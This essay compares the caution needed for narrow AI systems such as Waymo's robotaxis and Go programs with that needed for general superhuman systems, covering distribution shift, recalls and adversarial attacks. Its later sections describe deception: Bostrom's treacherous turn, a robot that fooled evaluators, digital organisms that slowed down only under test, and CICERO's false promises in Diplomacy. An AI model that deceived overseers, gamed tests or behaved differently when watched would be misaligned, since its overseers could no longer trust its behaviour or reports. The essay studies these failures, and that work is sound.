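# How much caution narrow AI systems and general systems beyond human ability require

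## Narrow systems, general systems and the meaning of caution

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough to release a system. One company may be building a driving controller, the software that turns a car's sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Another may be building a system that it hopes will surpass humans at most kinds of intellectual work. Neither can test every situation in advance, and safety researchers warn both that their system may fail in situations unlike those it learned from and that it may deceive the people who check it. These warnings may not deserve the same weight at both companies.

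A narrow system is an AI system whose training, inputs and actions all belong to one kind of task, such as driving or playing Go. A general system can learn, plan and act across most kinds of intellectual task. "Superhuman" means better than the best humans at the tasks in question, whether one or many, so a system can be both narrow and superhuman. How many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how far it acts without a person's approval are separate properties. People often confuse them because they picture a narrow system as a dim single-purpose machine and a general system as a brilliant mind that acts freely.

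### Breadth, ability and independence

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades systems on the way to human-level general AI, rates ability and breadth separately. Its ability scale runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled human, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", where the system outperforms everyone. A system's breadth is either narrow, covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's grade is based on its minimum performance over most tasks, so it may perform far above that grade on a few of them.

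Some researchers object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that breadth comes in degrees and propose five levels above zero, from mastery of a single game to the whole range of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, records the same objection. A graded scale seems more useful for questions of caution because it can distinguish a self-driving car, which handles a bundle of related tasks, from a Go program, which is narrower.

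Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their scale of independence on one from the car industry. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car never needs a human driver. At level 4, the car does all the driving, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. The version for AI in general runs from 0, a system that can act only as a person dictates, to 5, a system that performs every task without oversight.

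The table places four systems on the three scales. The scores out of five come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and the grades of ability come from Morris and colleagues. The protein predictor has no scores for breadth or independence, so its entries on those scales are based on what it does.

| System | Breadth of tasks | Level of ability | Independence of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving controller (Waymo) | The related tasks of driving: 2 | A car able to drive anywhere would probably reach the 99th percentile or above | Drives alone within set conditions, with remote human monitoring: 4 |
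| Go program (AlphaGo) | One game: 1 | 99th percentile; its successor AlphaZero is superhuman | Chooses every move; people start and end the games: 3 |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | One task | Superhuman | Low: returns a predicted shape, and a scientist decides what to do with it |
| Language-model agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | Several unlike domains: 3 | Uneven; chatbots of 2023 matched skilled adults at some tasks and fell short at most | Carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision: 3 |

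A narrow system can still do harm. By the scores above, a driverless car acts more independently than a language-model agent, and it also affects its surroundings more directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate that effect on a separate scale, where the Waymo car gets 4, the agent gets 3, and AlphaGo gets 1 because it can change only a game of Go.

The agent's scores are out of date, though, because they describe a model from 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI agents became more autonomous through 2025 as companies released more of them. It also reports that AI models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to weapons. A current agent would score higher on at least two of the three scales.

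AlphaFold's place on the scale of independence is debatable. Morris and colleagues put protein folding on the second-highest step of their own autonomy scale, which measures how person and machine divide the work, because the machine does the main intellectual labour and the human guides it. That scale is sensible for studying working relationships, but the caution a system requires depends more on whether its output has any effect in the world before a person has looked at it, and AlphaFold's output has no such effect.

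The same gap between ability and independence could exist in a far broader system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "oracles", systems that might answer questions at a superintelligent level yet pursue no goals of their own. How independent a system is also depends partly on its developer. Morris and colleagues point out that a company can still release a very capable general system as a tool that acts only on request. The same model becomes more independent when someone connects it to a browser, a memory and a set of software tools.

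### How a driving controller works

A driving controller runs a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Perception software turns the readings into objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist ahead and a parked van beyond her. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and in this case predicts that the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van. Planning software compares possible paths and selects one that leaves the cyclist room, obeys the traffic rules and does not jolt the passengers. Control software converts the path into steering, braking and motor commands. Some developers build each stage as a separate module, which engineers can test alone. Others train one network that maps sensor readings straight to a path or to commands. Such a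 network can learn to use details that a list of objects would omit, but engineers have fewer intermediate outputs to inspect when it fails. Some developers now also put general models inside the car, which makes the distinction between narrow and general systems less clear.

### Shift, error and deception

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations a developer used to train or test a system and those the system meets in use. *The Singapore Consensus* leaves self-driving cars outside its scope because they are narrow, but it uses one to illustrate how systems fail together, and the example also illustrates distribution shift. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may still be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may not behave quite as humans do. For example, suppose its controller has learned that oncoming drivers slow down when it edges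 into a junction, but a rival company's cars hold their speed. The car may then be unsafe even though nothing in its software has broken and every test on the old streets was accurate. The difference is systematic because the new traffic brings the same mismatch to every junction, unlike a single freak event such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

This worry may be more serious for narrow systems than for general ones. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow AI as a system that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure when its context changes even a little. A system able to learn new tasks might adapt by itself. But that is a rough generalization, and a system can adapt well without adapting in the way the developer wanted.

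Deception here means causing someone to believe something false because that belief serves the system's own objective, which is a stricter definition than the everyday one. If a car's display shows an empty lane where a motorcycle is riding, the passenger believes something false, and the consequences could be fatal. This is an error rather than deception, because the false belief doesn't serve any objective the car's controller has. An agent trained with rewards for finished work might report that a program passed its tests when it never ran them. This is deception if the agent produces such reports because people who believe them give the reward. The two cases can look alike from outside, but they differ in what produces the falsehood.

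The definition does not require a system to have an inner life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a parallel point about agency, that a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Likewise, "objective" can simply mean the outcome that a system's choices reliably tend towards, even as circumstances change. In deceptive alignment, a form of deception that matters especially to anyone who relies on tests, a system behaves as its developers wish during training or testing in order to pursue a different objective later.

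### Required caution

Required caution is the amount of evidence and the number of safeguards that a developer should demand before training, testing or releasing a system, which may be much more than developers actually demand. A driving controller on a closed track can hurt very few people, so most of the evidence and safeguards can wait until the car is about to drive in traffic. If a system could cause harm during training or testing, its developers would need some of the evidence before that stage.

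Developers can gather the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How strong the argument has to be depends on what the system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent that automates a single task, and continuous monitoring with a means of override for one that acts mostly alone. They expect any serious harm from a specialized agent to stay within its domain, whereas a general agent may spread risks from one part of the economy to another. The word "risky" alone doesn't distinguish how much supervision a system needs from how far its harm could spread. A driving controller, for example, needs close supervision because it acts mostly alone, but its narrowness should limit the harm to driving.

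### Bostrom's story of the driverless vehicles

The best-known argument that experience with narrow systems can mislead people about general ones is a story the philosopher Nick Bostrom told in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage. It comes from the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, a blog commentary from July 2014, ranks as the most important in the book.

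The story begins with AI systems that slowly become more capable and come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. They mostly do what people want, but occasionally one fails. A driverless truck drives into oncoming traffic, or a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators find that the controlling software made errors of judgment. Some people call for stricter oversight, while others call for better engineering to produce smarter systems with more common sense. The growing industry has momentum, and development continues. Cars crash less as their navigation software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their aim improves. The public concludes from this real-world data that, in general, the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

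Then a group of researchers makes progress on general machine intelligence. They keep their "seed AI", an early system able to improve itself, in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can affect nothing outside, and watch how it behaves. It behaves well, and better as they raise its intelligence. By this point anyone who still objects has a weak case. Earlier alarmists predicted disaster from robots and were wrong every time, the trend in the data favours smarter machines, and the sandbox results are as good as they could be. Whole industries and many scientific careers also depend on the work, and after most of a century of trying, the researchers are unwilling to stop just short of the goal. They let the system out, with catastrophic results.

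Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", a reversal he calls the treacherous turn. In this scenario, a system cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it grows more capable. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, without warning or provocation, and begins to reshape the world to fit its own goals.

He describes several ways a system could reach that point. In the simplest, the system cooperates while it is weak so that it can strike later. In a stranger one, the system does not need to survive. It may calculate that if the programmers shut it down, they will build a successor with similar goals. It may even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more.

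Another route requires no pretence at the start. Suppose a system's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do so only in the intended way, by giving useful answers, being pleasant and making money. Each gain in ability makes the sponsor more satisfied. Eventually the system can work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully and reliably. It does so if nobody can stop it by then, but otherwise it may conceal the idea until nobody can.

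The sponsor's story combines the two worries. Until the discovery, the system's good behaviour in tests is sincere. The discovery then changes the set of actions open to it. This resembles distribution shift, except that the system's own growth in ability has produced the new situation. The system begins to deceive only when it has something to hide and a reason to wait.

Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect the most extreme risks at the top two grades of general ability, where a system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. For every grade of narrow system, including superhuman ones, they expect the danger to come more from how people use it. They present this as a judgment alongside their classification and report no experiment to support it. Bostrom's story is a thought experiment, so it provides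 no experimental evidence either.

A developer of either kind of system would want firmer grounds for judging whether distribution shift and deception are smaller concerns for a driving controller than for a general system beyond human ability. Both developers would also want to know how the evidence and safeguards they demand should differ as a result.

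## Distribution shift in a driving controller

Driving is a narrow task, but it takes place in surroundings that nobody controls. Road crews close lanes, creeks flood, police officers overrule traffic lights, and the company that runs the car keeps changing its software. Any of these can put a controller in a situation unlike those it learned from, so distribution shift is a central danger for narrow systems too. A controller can also cause the shift, because each of its actions affects what its sensors record next.

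### How small errors compound

Developers can train a controller by imitation, recording human drivers and training a network to output what the human did in each situation. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a network's outputs don't affect its later inputs, which is true of labelling photographs but not of driving. Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up half a metre closer to the kerb than a human driver would have been. The recordings contain few examples of driving from that position, because good drivers rarely get into it. The network's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift even further from the situations in the training data.

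Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier. Let e be the chance per step that the controller picks a different action from the human's, averaged over the situations that human drivers get into. Let T be the number of steps in a trip, and score the damage at each step from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible. The controller's expected total damage then exceeds the human's by at most e × T². T is squared because a longer trip has more occasions for a first mistake and also leaves more time for that mistake to do damage.

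Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, or 600 in a one-minute trip, and errs once in 10,000 decisions. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would make 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 bad decisions per trip, or about one every 17 trips. With after-effects, the limit is 0.0001 × 600² = 36 bad steps per trip. The average would be that high if all the mistakes fell on the first step and the car never recovered from one. Then 6% of trips would go wrong at once and stay wrong for all 600 steps, and 6% of 600 is 36. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the trip, the average would be about 18. For a two-minute trip, the number of bad decisions without after-effects doubles to 0.12, but the limit quadruples to 144.

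The limit is a worst case, and a real car will often do better, since lane markings and kerbs help even a mediocre controller get back into position. But some problems show this kind of growth. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, so a wrong item makes the next one wrong too. With the numbers above, their formula for that problem gives about 17 mistakes in 600 steps.

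Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developers first train a network on the human recordings. They then let the network drive, perhaps sharing the controls with a human, and record the situations it gets into. An expert notes what he or she would have done in each. The developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the network, and repeat. After some rounds, the training data include the positions too close to the kerb and the steering that corrects them.

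If a controller errs at rate e in the situations that its own driving leads to, then on a trip of T steps it averages at most u × T × e more bad steps than the expert. Here u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the limit is 5 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.3 extra bad steps for the one-minute trip and 0.6 for the two-minute trip. Given enough data and rounds, DAgger finds a controller that meets this limit, apart from a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the trip. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods.

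The improvement depends on an expert being able to undo the controller's mistakes. A human can steer away from the kerb in a second or so, which keeps u small. If the wrong action puts the car in front of a train, u may be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again. The second limit also uses the network's error rate on the situations it creates for itself. These are messier than human driving, so a network that errs once in 10,000 steps on human driving may err more often on them. DAgger adds situations the controller would have encountered on the roads where the developers trained it, but it doesn't cover changes to the streets themselves, such as next year's roadworks.

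### Learning from the wrong cue

A controller can closely match human drivers in the recordings by relying on the wrong cue, which researchers call causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* gives the standard example of a network that learns to brake from video that includes the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The light is already on in most frames that show braking, so the network can predict braking from the light with very few errors. When the network drives, the light stays off until something applies the brakes, so the network doesn't brake when a child steps into the road.

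*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the mistake is easy to miss because a network that treats the light as a cause of braking can still have a low training error. Testing on held-out recordings won't expose it either, since the light and the braking go together there too. Engineers discover the problem when they let the network drive. So e can be tiny on human driving but large on the controller's own.

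De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found the effect in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. They also found that giving a network more information can make it drive worse, although most engineers would expect an extra sensor to help. The network in the example would have had to rely on the view of the road if the dashboard had been hidden. Their remedy is to intervene, either by letting the network act or by questioning the expert, to find out which cues determine the expert's actions.

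*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses a related fault called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a fraction of a second later. A network can therefore learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, and then fail to start moving when the light turns green.

### Rare events

Most driving is repetitive, but the rest is a "long tail" of an enormous variety of situations, each very rare. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

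A fleet encounters rare events much sooner than a single driver does. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, it said the company's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter an event that happens once in ten million miles every five weeks, on average. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it on average once in more than 750 years.

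One such event is the traffic break, in which a California Highway Patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while a crew clears debris or an accident ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car because he thought the officer probably did not want to be passed. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and tried to pass the patrol car. Hogan had no experience of traffic breaks, like a controller that had never encountered one, but he had learned outside driving what police officers are for. A system trained only to drive may lack that kind of knowledge, which supports the view that narrowness can make distribution shift worse.

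Events that a controller handles well one at a time can also cause trouble when many happen at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

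Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer. Twenty workers can answer 2,400 questions an hour. If a power cut makes each car send ten questions an hour, 10,000 arrive, and the queue grows by 7,600 every hour. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

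### One fault in thousands of cars

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars' software already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

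The older feature had caused no such trouble until another part of the software began sending it different inputs. This distribution shift happened inside the car, while the street stayed the same. The car could still drive, but it prioritized the wrong thing. This resembles goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

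Waymo first detected the behaviour on 22 September and corrected the software between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that it knew of 20 illegal passes, including one after the correction (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In one case, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

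A year later NHTSA (2026) opened a second inquiry, this time into the repair, because most of the incidents in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The number of incidents alone doesn't prove that the same fault survived, since they may have had several causes. In one case in January 2026, a remote worker made the error.

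Floods exposed a different weakness, in how the car responded to a danger its software had detected. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Floodwater from a San Antonio creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI reported in *Recall alert* (2026).

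Roadworks have caused the most persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when the cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to software that failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

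The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway trips across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls. The second concerned officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's signals and then something blocked its view of the officer, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

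| Recall filed | Vehicles | Situation | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Software update complete; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | At filing, limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy in development |
| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Software update complete; similar incidents followed in the autumn |
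| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Officers directing traffic by hand | Software update complete |

The recalls cover thousands of vehicles because the cars run the same software. In each of the three filings up to July, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles concerned had the defect. A human driver who misunderstands school buses endangers the children on one route, whereas a software release that handles them wrongly puts the same fault in every car that receives it, and each car will make the mistake wherever the circumstances that trigger it arise.

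Shared software also removes the protection that comes from drivers making errors independently. Suppose seven human drivers each have a one in a hundred chance of misreading a line of cones. If they judge independently, the chance that all seven misread it is one in a hundred trillion. Seven copies of one controller in the same conditions may all misread it if one does, which is roughly what happened on 18 May. Human drivers aren't fully independent, since they tend to follow the car in front. When a Waymo car wrongly passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, the human driver behind it did the same. But nobody can introduce the same new error to every human driver in five cities overnight, as a software update can across a fleet.

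A fleet needs more evidence before each release than a single car would, but its operator can also correct a known fault faster. Waymo owns its cars and can correct them all within days, which no authority can do with human drivers.

### Crash rates

A system with all these faults can still be safer than a human driver. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Waymo made similar claims a year earlier, and NPR noted that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the view that its cars are safer than human drivers.

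Raw crash counts can mislead because they tend to rise with the number of cars on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That figure mostly reflects Waymo's share of the state's driverless cars, and it doesn't show who was at fault. In Los Angeles, accidents involving the company's cars tripled in 2025 as it added vehicles, but the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

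The percentages also deserve some caution because they come from the company and depend on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. Low-speed city streets produce different crashes from freeways, so a fair comparison has to match the roads. Human drivers also leave many small collisions unreported. The figures are weakest for deaths. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, a distance over which American drivers are involved in little more than one death, so even a record with no deaths would have shown little about the risk of fatal crashes. The formal treatment of testing addresses how many miles without a failure would be enough.

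Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described above. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so these added nothing to its crash rate. Yet the DMV judged the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because workers were in the zones the cars entered. A fleet's record is also an average over many software releases, and the miles it drove before August 2025 couldn't have revealed a fault that arrived with that month's release. After reading these figures, a passenger might reasonably trust the car on an ordinary street and still have doubts about a freeway with roadworks.

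### Superhuman play with gaps

The game of Go provides a cleaner test of whether excellent average performance rules out serious gaps. Its rules never change, there is no weather, and a program can practise against itself as long as its developers can pay for the computing. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it.

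The second program found what the researchers call a cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond in time. The attack could still win even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of them.

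KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports that an attacking program, after some retraining, still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 the developers also added positions from the newer attacks. The researchers retrained their attacker again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions a move. The new rings had different shapes inside, which a human player would have handled easily.

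These win rates were lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training made the attack harder. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured. Waymo's problem with roadworks may be similar, since its cars entered closed lanes again after an update meant to prevent this.

KataGo's losses show that a narrow system can be superhuman and still fail badly in situations that a person finds simple, and that its average score does not predict these failures. They do not show how often a controller will go wrong in ordinary traffic, because the attacker played a great many games in search of a weakness, and hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a robotaxi fail.

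### Containing the failures

Because developers can't remove every gap, they try to limit what happens when a car reaches one. The first limit is the car's operational design domain. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the places and times at which a car might meet deep water on a fast road. Such measures are quick because the controller doesn't have to learn anything new, but someone has to know where the boundary lies. Developers can exclude a road that often floods or a closure planned last week, but not a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

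Inside the domain, developers rely on runtime monitoring, software that checks during the drive for signs of trouble, such as sensors that disagree or an object that fits no known category. Monitoring has to detect the problem and also trigger a suitable response. The car in San Antonio detected the problem but didn't respond suitably. Waymo's summer update for roadworks made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This is sensible because a car that slows down only once it is certain may already be among the workers.

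The usual last resort is to stop, which a car can do but an aircraft in flight can't. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a child in Santa Monica, California. It braked and came to rest almost at once, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Stopping is less safe in a fast freeway lane, and the San Francisco power cut showed that many stopped cars can together become a hazard. Some of the robotaxis there were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and remote helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear that kind of jam.

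Remote help can fail because the connection goes down or because the helper is wrong. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) raised the first danger, because the same power cut had knocked out cellular networks. The second occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB found that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The software had asked for help, as its designers would want from an uncertain system, but the worker's wrong answer led to the violation.

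After a failure, the company can recall the software and retrain it. This process resembles DAgger on the scale of a fleet. The cars get into situations that nobody foresaw, engineers work out what the cars should have done, and the next version learns from those examples. The process also has DAgger's limits, because the examples come only from situations the fleet has already encountered, and some mistakes can't be undone. According to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the freeway incidents of November 2026 came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over when the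 software makes a mistake.

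## What a system needs in order to deceive

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes because their software misjudged the roadworks. These were errors rather than deception, because nobody's false belief helped to cause them. What a system needs in order to deceive depends on the kind of deception. Training can reward a robot for a movement that happens to mislead people, even if the robot has no representation of those people. A game-playing program can bluff if it can predict how its opponents will respond. A deceptively aligned system must also represent its own training and plan beyond it, because it behaves well in tests as a means to a later objective.

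### Misleading without a model of the observer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score to maximise. People compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, and training made the behaviour they preferred more common. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

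OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. It instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators saw the scene from one angle and couldn't distinguish a grasp from a hand that was in the way. A clumsy hand will sometimes block the camera's view of the object by accident. If the evaluators prefer those clips, training will produce more of them, without the robot needing any information about cameras, people or beliefs.

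OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. This probably worked because the robot had learned one movement and had no general way to fool people. A system that could predict what the evaluators would see might have found another trick. It is debatable whether the robot's behaviour counts as deception. The robot was rewarded because the evaluators believed something false, but the movement would have fooled them from only one camera angle, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the robot reliably pursued approval.

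Even very simple programs can start behaving differently when tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one from the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

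Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster outside. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

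*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents the behavior of a group of digital organisms as a real case of the reversal that Bostrom described. The resemblance is close, since the organisms copied themselves slowly in a test and faster outside it, but no organism predicted what would happen if it failed. The test deleted programs that copied quickly, so the survivors were those whose code happened to slow down during the test.

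The case is therefore weak evidence about systems that scheme, but a developer of narrow systems should still take it seriously. Suppose a company rejects every version of its driving controller that fails a fixed set of simulated junctions. It may end up with a version that handles those junctions and few others, even though the controller has no concept of being tested. Varying the junctions would help, but Ofria's experience suggests that the company should also measure how the controller drives on real roads.

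### Bluffing inside a game

A system can deceive more flexibly when its choices depend on how others will respond. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collects several examples from games. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game *StarCraft II*, sent troops to one area as a distraction while it prepared to attack elsewhere. Both programs had a clear objective, winning, and their opponents' false beliefs helped them achieve it.

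Meta's CICERO, which played the board game *Diplomacy*, is a more complicated case. In the game, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they are free to break their promises. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a planning module predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose CICERO's move in response. A language model turned the planned moves into messages. Before sending a message, CICERO estimated how it would change the other players' moves, and it discarded messages it expected to worsen its prospects. It therefore had a working model of the other players, though it modeled their moves more than their thoughts.

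The researchers designed CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" by basing its messages on the moves it was currently planning. In 40 online games against 82 people in 2022, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Park and colleagues examined the game records and found repeated deception. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, after a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

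According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, one of CICERO's developers said it was designed never to backstab intentionally but "sometimes it changes its mind". Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the promise to England, because CICERO had already arranged the attack with Germany.

CICERO's design suggests how false promises could get through. Its planning module chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model relied on predictions of what a human would do, so a promise about the future might not match any plan. The language model had also learned from human games, in which lying is common. A filter was meant to remove messages that contradicted the planned moves, but it caught only 65% of them in a small test. The filter that protected CICERO's prospects could make deception more likely, because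 it would tend to discard a message that warned England of the attack and keep one that reassured it.

It is unclear whether CICERO made the promise because England would believe it or because human players say such things. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities. A system can produce a deceptive message without selecting it because it is deceptive. England loses the North Sea in either case, but a developer who wants to prevent more false promises needs to know which explanation is right.

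CICERO's skill at deception also had limits. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later confirmed that CICERO can win most games but found that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. Its planning also did not extend to its developers or its own training.

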